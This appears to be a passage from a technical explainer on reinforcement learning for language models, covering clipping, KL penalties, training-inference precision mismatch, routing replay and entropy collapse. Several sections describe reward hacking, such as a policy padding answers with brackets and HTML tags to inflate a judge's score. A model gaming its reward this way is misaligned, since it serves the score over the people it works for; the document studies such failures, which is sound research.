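| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The quadratic penalty preserved much more of what the model could do before training than clipping did, with little loss on the chat benchmarks. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the gains in quality are real and that clipping had inflated its win rate through longer answers. Length still inflates the penalty's win rate too, since its raw win rate is well above its length-adjusted one. The pattern was the same with the KL penalty switched off, and the quadratic penalty then scored slightly higher than clipping on Arena-Hard.

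These results may come from the shape of the penalty or from slower training. Çağatan and colleagues kept the default settings for both methods, so their results don't show whether clipping with a lower learning rate, a narrower clipping range or an earlier stop would have preserved the same abilities. DPPO's experiments have the reverse problem, because its policy had gained more reward by the time of the comparison. Comparing each method with clipping at the same KL divergence from the reference model would show whether it produces better answers for the same amount of change, or only changes the policy faster or slower.

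## What happens when the samples come from a slightly different model?

A trust region limits how far the policy moves from the policy that generated the samples. These policies differ for two separate reasons. Training changes the policy after it generates the responses, which is called policy staleness. The generation software also computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, even when both load the same weights, which is called training–inference mismatch.

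Samples become stale mainly because engineers take several gradient steps on each batch. They accept this because extra hardware lets them sample more responses at once but doesn't make a single long response finish sooner. Some systems also keep generating responses during training, so parts of one response can come from successive versions of the policy.

Mismatch arises unintentionally because training uses one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another, such as FSDP or Megatron, to compute gradients. In theory they do the same arithmetic, but they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding because precision is limited. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. After "The problem states", the generation software produced "that", but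 the training software's most likely next token was a colon and a line break. In a run with a smaller model, the two programs' log-probabilities differed very little on average, but for some tokens they differed by about 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy as computed by the generation software, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the same weights in the training software, and $\pi$ the current policy. Zheng and colleagues split each token's probability ratio into the two gaps:

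$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Suppose the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.60, the training software gives it 0.45, and later updates lower that to 0.405. The mismatch factor is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, the staleness factor is 0.405/0.45 = 0.9, and the full ratio is their product, 0.675. With one update per batch, the staleness factor is 1, but the mismatch factor is still 0.75.

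### Why both gaps have to be small

A reward belongs to a whole response, so the exact objective weights it by the ratio for the whole response:

$$J^{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right]$$

That ratio is the product of the token ratios. Writing each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and multiplying out gives

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{s<t} \delta_s \delta_t + \dots$$

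If the $\delta_t$ are small, one can drop every term that multiplies two or more of them. The gradient of what remains is the gradient of the sum of the token ratios, so

$$\nabla J^{\text{seq}} \approx \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}\, R(x,y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the surrogate objective behind TRPO and PPO, with the reward in place of the advantage. Zheng and colleagues therefore call token-level training a first-order approximation to training on whole responses.

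The approximation's accuracy depends on the total gap over a response. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.0001, the true product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With the ratios of 1.01 from the earlier example, the approximation gives 11 instead of about 21,000. Real gaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so this example is a bad case, but it shows why the mismatch per token must be very small when responses are long.

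### Removing the correction

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model, using 4,096 mathematics problems and a checker that gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. They trained in 16-bit precision but generated text in 8-bit to make the mismatch large. Each gradient step used 1,024 responses. Their baseline algorithm, MiniRL, multiplies each token's gradient by the full ratio $\pi/\mu$, capped at 5, and bases clipping on the staleness factor alone.

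With one update per batch, MiniRL was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the weight that corrects for mismatch, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's loss by its length, which also breaks the approximation, lowered the scores but didn't destabilise training.

The first-order argument doesn't fully explain that collapse. The token-level gradient already ignores the ratios of all the other tokens in the response. Ignoring a token's own ratio as well has a different effect because, without that weight, the policy drifts even when every response gets the same reward (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*).

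Suppose the generation software gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the training software gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to the first token's logit is $+0.4$ when the first token is sampled and $-0.6$ when the second is. If both earn a reward of 1, the average is $-0.1$ instead of zero. A baseline can therefore change the average gradient, because the samples don't follow the training software's probabilities. Weighting each sample by its training probability divided by its generation probability, which gives weights of 1.2 and 0.8, restores the average to zero.

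The drift pulls the training probabilities towards those of the generation software when the reward is 1, and pushes them further apart when it is $-1$. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't solve this, because every continuation may have a negative advantage after a bad opening. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average gradient of $\log \pi$ under the sampling distribution, here $-0.1$, from each sample's gradient. This removes the drift without using ratios, and changes nothing when the two distributions agree.

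### Replaying the expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to both gaps. In each layer, a router scores the sub-networks, called experts, for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A rounding error can reverse the order of two experts with nearly equal scores, and the token's probability is then computed with different weights. An update to the router can have the same effect.

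Routing replay records which experts processed each token and makes the training software use the same ones. Engineers can record these choices when the training software processes the samples with the old weights, which removes routing changes due to staleness. Recording them during generation instead also removes routing changes due to mismatch. Either way, the model trains with experts that its current router might not choose, so the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that will run.

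Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from replay with one update per batch. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or replay. Recording from the training software worked better with two updates, but recording during generation worked better with four and eight. At high staleness, recording from the training software didn't keep training stable. All the stable recipes reached similar peak scores, so the choice of recipe mattered mainly for avoiding collapse.

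Recorded routes also go out of date as the router learns. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small predictor to each router. During generation, the predictor adjusts the expert scores towards those the router is likely to give a few updates later, and the training software then replays these predicted choices. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO and this method scored 40.3% on the 2024 AIME competition, 12.3 points more than with ordinary replay. Replay may matter less with a different trust region. In Qi and colleagues' large runs on the same base model, DPPO without replay beat GRPO and CISPO with replay.

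### Is the ratio necessary?

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, seem to contradict Zheng and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model has to reach a target number and a checker scores the result. GRPO uses the probability ratio both to weight each token's gradient and to decide which tokens to clip. With two updates per batch, replacing the weight with 1 hardly affected training, but removing clipping made it unstable.

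The two groups removed different corrections, however. Zhang and colleagues recompute the old probabilities in the training software, so their ratio is $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which reflects only staleness. Zheng and colleagues removed $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, which reflects only mismatch. The Countdown runs therefore show that a slightly stale batch needs little reweighting, but they don't test whether mismatch needs correcting.

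Other evidence also indicates that clipping matters more than weighting when samples are stale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes runs on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model and 32 updates per batch. With clipping, accuracy was 52% to 54%, about the same as the 52.6% from fresh samples. Ignoring staleness gave 48% and 49% with two random seeds, and weighting without clipping gave 48% and 46%. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing clipping made the gradient about 200 times longer and changed its direction by 51 degrees.

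But the need for clipping also depends on the size of the updates. When Zhang and colleagues stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, removing clipping no longer destabilised training within 300 steps. The final reward was 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it.

### A collapse with one update per batch

Zhang and colleagues also found that GRPO collapsed within 800 steps when they took only one update per batch. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent the collapse, and the reward in that run fell to zero around step 900. They attribute the collapse to the lack of a trust region, since clipping never acts when there is only one update per batch.

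Their remedy, likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), needs no old probabilities. It averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens under the current policy and discards the response's gradient if the average exceeds $-0.15$, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The justification is a formula for the smallest KL divergence that results from changing one outcome's probability $p$ by a small amount $\Delta$:

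$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

For a change of 0.005, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.00005 when $p = 0.5$ but 0.0013 when $p = 0.99$. The bound is equally high when $p$ is near zero, but policies rarely sample responses with a low average, and discarding those responses too brought no benefit.

LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. With several updates per batch, it matched GRPO on mathematics, averaging 26.0% against 25.5% for one model and 34.0% against 33.0% for another. An epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37 because LGPO does not recompute old probabilities. The choice of responses to discard mattered, since discarding the same share at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Training also collapsed when the gate removed only likely responses with positive advantages and kept those with negative ones. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that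 a few strong penalties on likely tokens drive collapse.

However, GRPO may have collapsed because of uncorrected mismatch rather than the missing trust region. Zhang and colleagues note that vLLM's probabilities differ from the training software's, but none of their GRPO runs corrects for this. Their GRPO makes one update per batch, so it is much like the uncorrected run that collapsed for Zheng and colleagues, possibly for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues' corrected run stayed stable, also with no active clipping. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it is still a hypothesis.

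The closest test comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. It introduces VeXact, generation software whose probabilities match the training software's to the last bit. The experiment used plain REINFORCE with one update per batch, so no clipping could hide the effect. All the runs in this table used checkers' rewards and one update per batch:

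| Experiment | Model | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30B mixture of experts | Corrected by weights | Stable |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30B mixture of experts | Uncorrected | Rapid collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3B | Uncorrected | Collapse within 800 steps |
| VeXact comparison | 30B mixture of experts | Uncorrected | Decline after step 280 |
| VeXact comparison | 30B mixture of experts | None | Stable |

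In the VeXact comparison, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 29% to 7% with ordinary vLLM but reached 53% with matched software. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact. So training without a trust region can work when there is no mismatch, which makes the hypothesis plausible for the Countdown runs too.

In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, GRPO with 16 updates per batch stayed stable for 800 steps despite the same uncorrected mismatch. This complicates the case that the mismatch causes instability, though clipping may have removed the most harmful updates there. Repeating the Countdown run with one update per batch and matched software for sampling and training would show whether the mismatch was the cause.

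### Which policy to measure from

A trust region can measure distance from $\mu$ or from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. In the earlier example, the token's ratio is 0.675 relative to $\mu$ and 0.9 relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If the token's advantage is negative, clipping at 0.8 keeps the update from lowering its probability further when the ratio is relative to $\mu$, but not when it is relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

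Qi and colleagues found that distance has to be measured from $\mu$. On their 1,460 solvable mathematics problems, with four updates per batch, MiniRL collapsed even though its importance weights corrected for the mismatch. DPPO had been stable, but it also collapsed when they measured its divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of $\mu$. Their mask for limiting large falls in probability also worked with $\mu$ and failed with $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The DPPO and mask comparisons changed only the reference policy, so they are strong evidence that this choice affects stability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested.

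It is still unclear why MiniRL collapsed in one study but stayed stable in Zheng and colleagues' runs. Uncorrected mismatch can't be the reason, because both groups used the full ratio $\pi/\mu$ as the weight. But Zheng and colleagues used 1,024 responses per update, compared with 128 in the other study, and needed routing replay to keep training stable with several updates. Either difference might matter, but neither group tested them.

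When the limit is on the ratio, measuring from $\mu$ means that rounding errors alone can trigger clipping. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that should have learned its only task, writing shorter responses, within a few steps. Instead, a precision gap caused "phantom" clipping that prevented convergence. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the probabilities were identical in both programs, no tokens were clipped and training stayed stable.

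Computing ratios relative to $\mu$ isn't always enough either. In the VeXact experiments on the same 1,460 problems, GRPO with matched software held a training reward of about 0.93. With ordinary vLLM and ratios relative to $\mu$, the reward fell to about 0.4. With recomputed old probabilities, it fell to 0.4, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. During the early decline, the estimated KL divergence from the recomputed policy looked normal, so an engineer monitoring only that estimate would have missed the problem.

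### Capping the weights

The weight $\pi/\mu$ can be very large for rare tokens, so many systems cap it, a method called truncated importance sampling. When Qi and colleagues added a cap of 3 to two methods, both collapsed sooner than they did without it. They suggest this happened because the cap mostly weakens the gradients of rare tokens, as ratio clipping does.

This doesn't make caps harmful in general. Zheng and colleagues' stable runs used a cap of 5, as did Qi and colleagues' large runs with DPPO. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adding capped mismatch weights to GRPO raised its peak training accuracy from 73% to 82% in one software framework and from 84% to 88% in another, although both runs still collapsed. These results are compatible with the later experiment because the FP16 paper tested capped weights against no mismatch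 correction, while the later experiment tested them against uncapped weights.

Discarding whole responses can help further. In the VeXact experiments, capping each token's mismatch weight and rejecting responses whose total mismatch was too large came close to the results with matched software. Rejecting responses by the full ratio worked less well, because that ratio also includes changes from the policy's own updates. In the 2025 experiments by Qi and colleagues, whole-response weights with a rejection rule were the only correction that prevented collapse in the usual 16-bit format, but training was slow because those weights are so noisy.

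### Making the two programs agree

Correction weights fix the gradient, but training still optimizes the policy under the training software's probabilities, while users get responses from the generation software. Reducing the mismatch between the two programs avoids this problem.

The simplest way to reduce the mismatch is to change the number format. Most training uses BF16, which covers a wide range but stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction. FP16 also takes 16 bits but stores 10 bits of the fraction. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that using FP16 for both sampling and training made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

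FP16 training reached 99% accuracy on the 1,460 problems and 39% on the 2024 AIME, while the best corrected BF16 run reached 95% and 34%. FP16 also made training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, a Llama-based model and runs that update only a small set of added weights.

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Even a plain policy gradient with importance weights and no clipping stayed stable with four updates per batch. A similar method collapsed in Qi and colleagues' later BF16 test on the same problems, and they took this as evidence that a trust region is essential. The FP16 result suggests that mismatch caused much of that instability. The comparison isn't exact, because the FP16 method weighted whole responses and the later one weighted individual tokens.

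Training in BF16 while generating in 32-bit precision was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. With FP16, training code has to rescale the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. Even then, very large models may produce numbers above FP16's maximum of about 65,000.

Engineers can also make the calculations identical in training and generation. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers checked every operation in the forward pass, used vLLM's versions in the training software and wrote matching code for the gradients. VeXact takes a similar approach and fixes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slows it down somewhat. Engineers have to extend this work to each new type of model, and they can't use the common shortcut of generating in 8-bit precision while training in 16-bit.

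The experiments on mismatch used rewards from checkers or simple rules such as response length. The mismatch exists before anything scores a response, so the same precautions should apply to a learned reward. They would stop rounding errors from distorting the update, but they can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong response higher.

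## Why can a model get worse while its reward is still rising?

Clipping, trust regions and matching the sampling and training software keep each update close to what its samples can support, but they don't limit where the policy ends up after thousands of updates. A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, many of them written by the starting model or a similar one, and it has to extrapolate when it scores anything else. Training can therefore move in small, stable steps towards responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

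### How small steps add up

In the earlier example of a policy with two equally likely responses and a single weight, an update that raises the weight by 0.05 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0003 from the previous policy, far below TRPO's limit of 0.01. After 100 such updates, the policy gives the favoured response 99.3% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.65. The divergences of the 100 steps add up to at most about 0.03, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved.

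If the reward model is right about the favoured response, the drift is an improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when it is only partly right. A "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and policies trained on "proxy" reward models that had learned from its preferences. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

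$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the proxy. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 20. By 81 it has lost about two fifths of its gain, while the proxy reward may still be climbing.

### A run that looked healthy

In the plain PPO run from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the learned reward rose and the answers grew longer but not correspondingly better. The reward model's errors may explain this. On the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human choices, it favoured much longer answers, many of which contained made-up facts. A similar English reward model gave lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. Such errors do little harm while the policy rarely writes the overrated answers, but training makes those answers more common because it reinforces whatever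 raises the score. The paper didn't test this explanation by correcting the reward model's bias towards longer answers.

Test accuracy also did not predict how well PPO would perform. A reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO performed poorly when it started from the 200-step version.

Several changes made training converge, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept it stable for long. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, answers improved even though the policy stayed very close to the reference model. Changing PPO's clip range had little effect. Changing the entropy bonus's threshold by 10% was enough to make training fail.

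These comparisons rely mostly on training curves, which are always smooth when the policy barely moves. However, human judges also preferred the model trained with the final recipe, which includes the KL penalty, to the starting model. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, they preferred the trained model's answers 62% of the time and the starting model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%.

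A rearrangement of the KL penalty shows why the two penalties overlap:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, so the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. The penalty's other term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Without that term, an entropy bonus can reward random text, which may be why it needs such careful tuning.

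### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty can go in two places. PPO usually puts it in the reward, subtracting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token and adding the reward model's score at the last one. The penalties are then included in the advantages, so if a token leads into unusual text, the penalties on later tokens also lower that token's advantage.

GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates it directly, so the choice of formula matters. The plain log-ratio averages to the KL divergence, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero like a baseline term. Putting it in the loss would therefore produce no penalty on average. GRPO instead uses

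$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

which also averages to the KL divergence and has the gradient $(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The table compares how strongly each version pulls on a sampled token, before multiplying by $\beta$ and ignoring baselines and later tokens. Positive numbers lower the token's probability.

| Token's probability relative to the reference model | Penalty in the reward | GRPO's penalty in the loss |
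|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as high | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 times as high | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.3 | −9 |
| One thousandth | −6.9 | −999 |

A policy that exploits a reward model overuses some tokens, and GRPO's penalty hardly increases as the overuse gets worse. The penalty can also produce huge gradients when the policy samples a token it has made very unlikely. With fresh samples, the penalty's average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, a different divergence from the one in the original objective. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Shah and colleagues, which found that several common KL estimators give biased gradients and can affect stability.

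### How strong should the penalty be?

When Ziegler and colleagues trained models with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds, the models sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

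If the target is 8 and the divergence is 10, the relative error is 0.25. The clip reduces this to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. At that rate, $\beta$ takes about 35 updates to double and about 116 to grow tenfold.

A controller like this can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward in a PPO run with adaptive KL control started to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy drifting so far that the KL term dominated the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher learned reward with a much larger divergence, but the higher reward doesn't show that its answers were better.

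Human ratings provide better evidence. Ouyang and colleagues got poor ratings with $\beta$ at 0 and at 2, and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02, though these values apply only to their reward model's scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, however, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. Stopping an unpenalised run earlier would have done about as well. The two results are compatible if the penalty mainly determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. Limiting that distance is still useful because engineers can't tell during training when true quality has peaked.

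### How far can one trust a reward model?

Tang and colleagues derived a bound on the reward model's average error over the policy's own responses. Let $D_\pi$ be the distribution of prompts and responses under the policy, $D_{\text{train}}$ the distribution on which the reward model learned, $\hat r$ the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

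Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model's typical error on its training distribution is 0.1. If 1% of the training responses have an unusual style and the policy now uses that style half the time, the first factor is 5. The average reward could then be wrong by 0.5, half the full range, although the KL divergence is only 1.6. This is a worst case, with the errors concentrated in the unusual style, but training on the learned reward tends to move the policy toward responses with such errors.

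They also analysed the common shortcut of clipping the log-ratio in the KL penalty to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Clipping reduces noise but adds a bias that more samples can't remove. Their rule for balancing noise and bias would clip about 13% of the log-ratios for 1,000 prompts with eight responses each, at 95% confidence. The rule minimises an upper bound on the error in estimating the objective, and they support it with proofs, not training runs. Clipping could also backfire, because the penalty stops growing where the policy has drifted furthest. With $\tau = 3$, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely gets about the same penalty as one that has become 20 times as likely.

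How far the policy can usefully move also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled training as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward satisfies

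$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

If $p$ is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6, and a million support 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 14%. Beyond that divergence, the bound allows no further improvement, though it doesn't prove that quality will fall.

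Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. However, they optimised by picking the best of several samples or reweighting the policy, so the tests didn't include the gradient noise and drift of a PPO run. The model behind the law also treats responses as unrelated, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers, so it can't give a value of $K$ for a particular run.

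### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

Many recent projects train reasoning models without a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and notes that the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. A checker that compares final answers is just as accurate when the policy has moved far from its starting point, so there is less reason to limit that movement.

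Their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems compare the two kinds of reward directly. They trained the same small Qwen models with a rule-based checker and with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy in percent:

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
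| Checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the checker, the KL penalty either lowered accuracy or made little difference. But when the judge provided the reward, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty. In a run with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply as the policy filled its answers with extra brackets and new HTML tags. The experiment shows how a fallible score makes the penalty more useful even when the task has a correct answer, though it doesn't use a reward model trained on human comparisons.

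### Entropy collapse

Checkers don't prevent every kind of collapse. In many reasoning runs, the policy's entropy falls sharply early in training. Its answers become nearly identical, so it finds few new solutions, and responses within a group increasingly receive the same reward.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, from 2025, traces this to a covariance. For a small change $\Delta z_a$ in each token's logit, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by

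$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, raising the more likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, while raising the other's by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount. Policy gradients raise the logits of tokens with positive advantages, which in a competent model are mostly tokens that were already likely. The covariance was therefore positive for most of training, and entropy kept falling.

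The paper also fitted the relation $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$ between entropy $H$ and benchmark performance $R$. Under this relation, performance improves only as entropy falls, and it peaks at $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. The relation doesn't hold in general. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus.

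Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that entropy shifted even when rewards were random, so clipping alone can change it. In Jin and colleagues' runs, Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse, while loosening the lower clipping limit made it worse. A higher sampling temperature only delays the collapse, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

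Two remedies target the covariance directly. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary by the methods' developers, gives these average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, with rewards from a checker:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
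| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

In a longer test in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers ran to the length limit and almost all failed, leaving few groups of answers with the reward differences the model needed to recover. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early but still scored 71.0%. These results support inspecting a run when its entropy is low, but not treating high entropy as a goal in itself.

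### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

A KL penalty holds the policy back whether it is moving towards better answers or towards the reward model's mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues tried to discourage only the second kind of movement. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in the learned reward. Odd formatting that confuses a judge would be an example. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared length of the policy gradient:

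$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The penalty's gradient can be estimated by computing the policy gradient, moving the weights a small step along it, computing the gradient again on the same responses, and dividing the difference between the two gradients by the step size. In one set-up, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, an increase that is small compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

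They tested the method on general instructions with reward models that had learned from the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model judged the final answers against reference answers, which gave these win rates in percent:

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
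| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

In the mathematics runs with the language-model judge, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% and 67.8% for the two model sizes, well above the results with the KL penalty. It also helped with the checker, reaching 56.2% and 75.7%.

A related experiment casts doubt on the idea that the policy's total distance from its starting point is what matters. Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but regularly replaced the reference model with the current policy, which let the policy drift further. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way won 78.1% of comparisons against reference summaries, up from 62.2% with a fixed reference model. No fixed penalty strength matched this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, gained nothing from the method. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to long rounds of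 training, in which the gradient eventually shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

The theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which may not hold for text. Gradient regularisation could also steer a policy towards a flat region where the reward model is consistently wrong, for example because it generally prefers long answers. The language-model tests used automated judges and models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the method isn't yet an established replacement for the KL penalty.

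### Retraining the reward model

One can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, instead of keeping the policy near the reward model's data. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during policy training. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed reward model. On the simpler style tasks, retraining made no clear difference.

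Retraining also creates a feedback loop, since the policy now generates the data that shape its future reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that an ordinary policy gradient leaves out this effect. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ denotes the weights of a reward model fully retrained on the policy's responses, the complete gradient is

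$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

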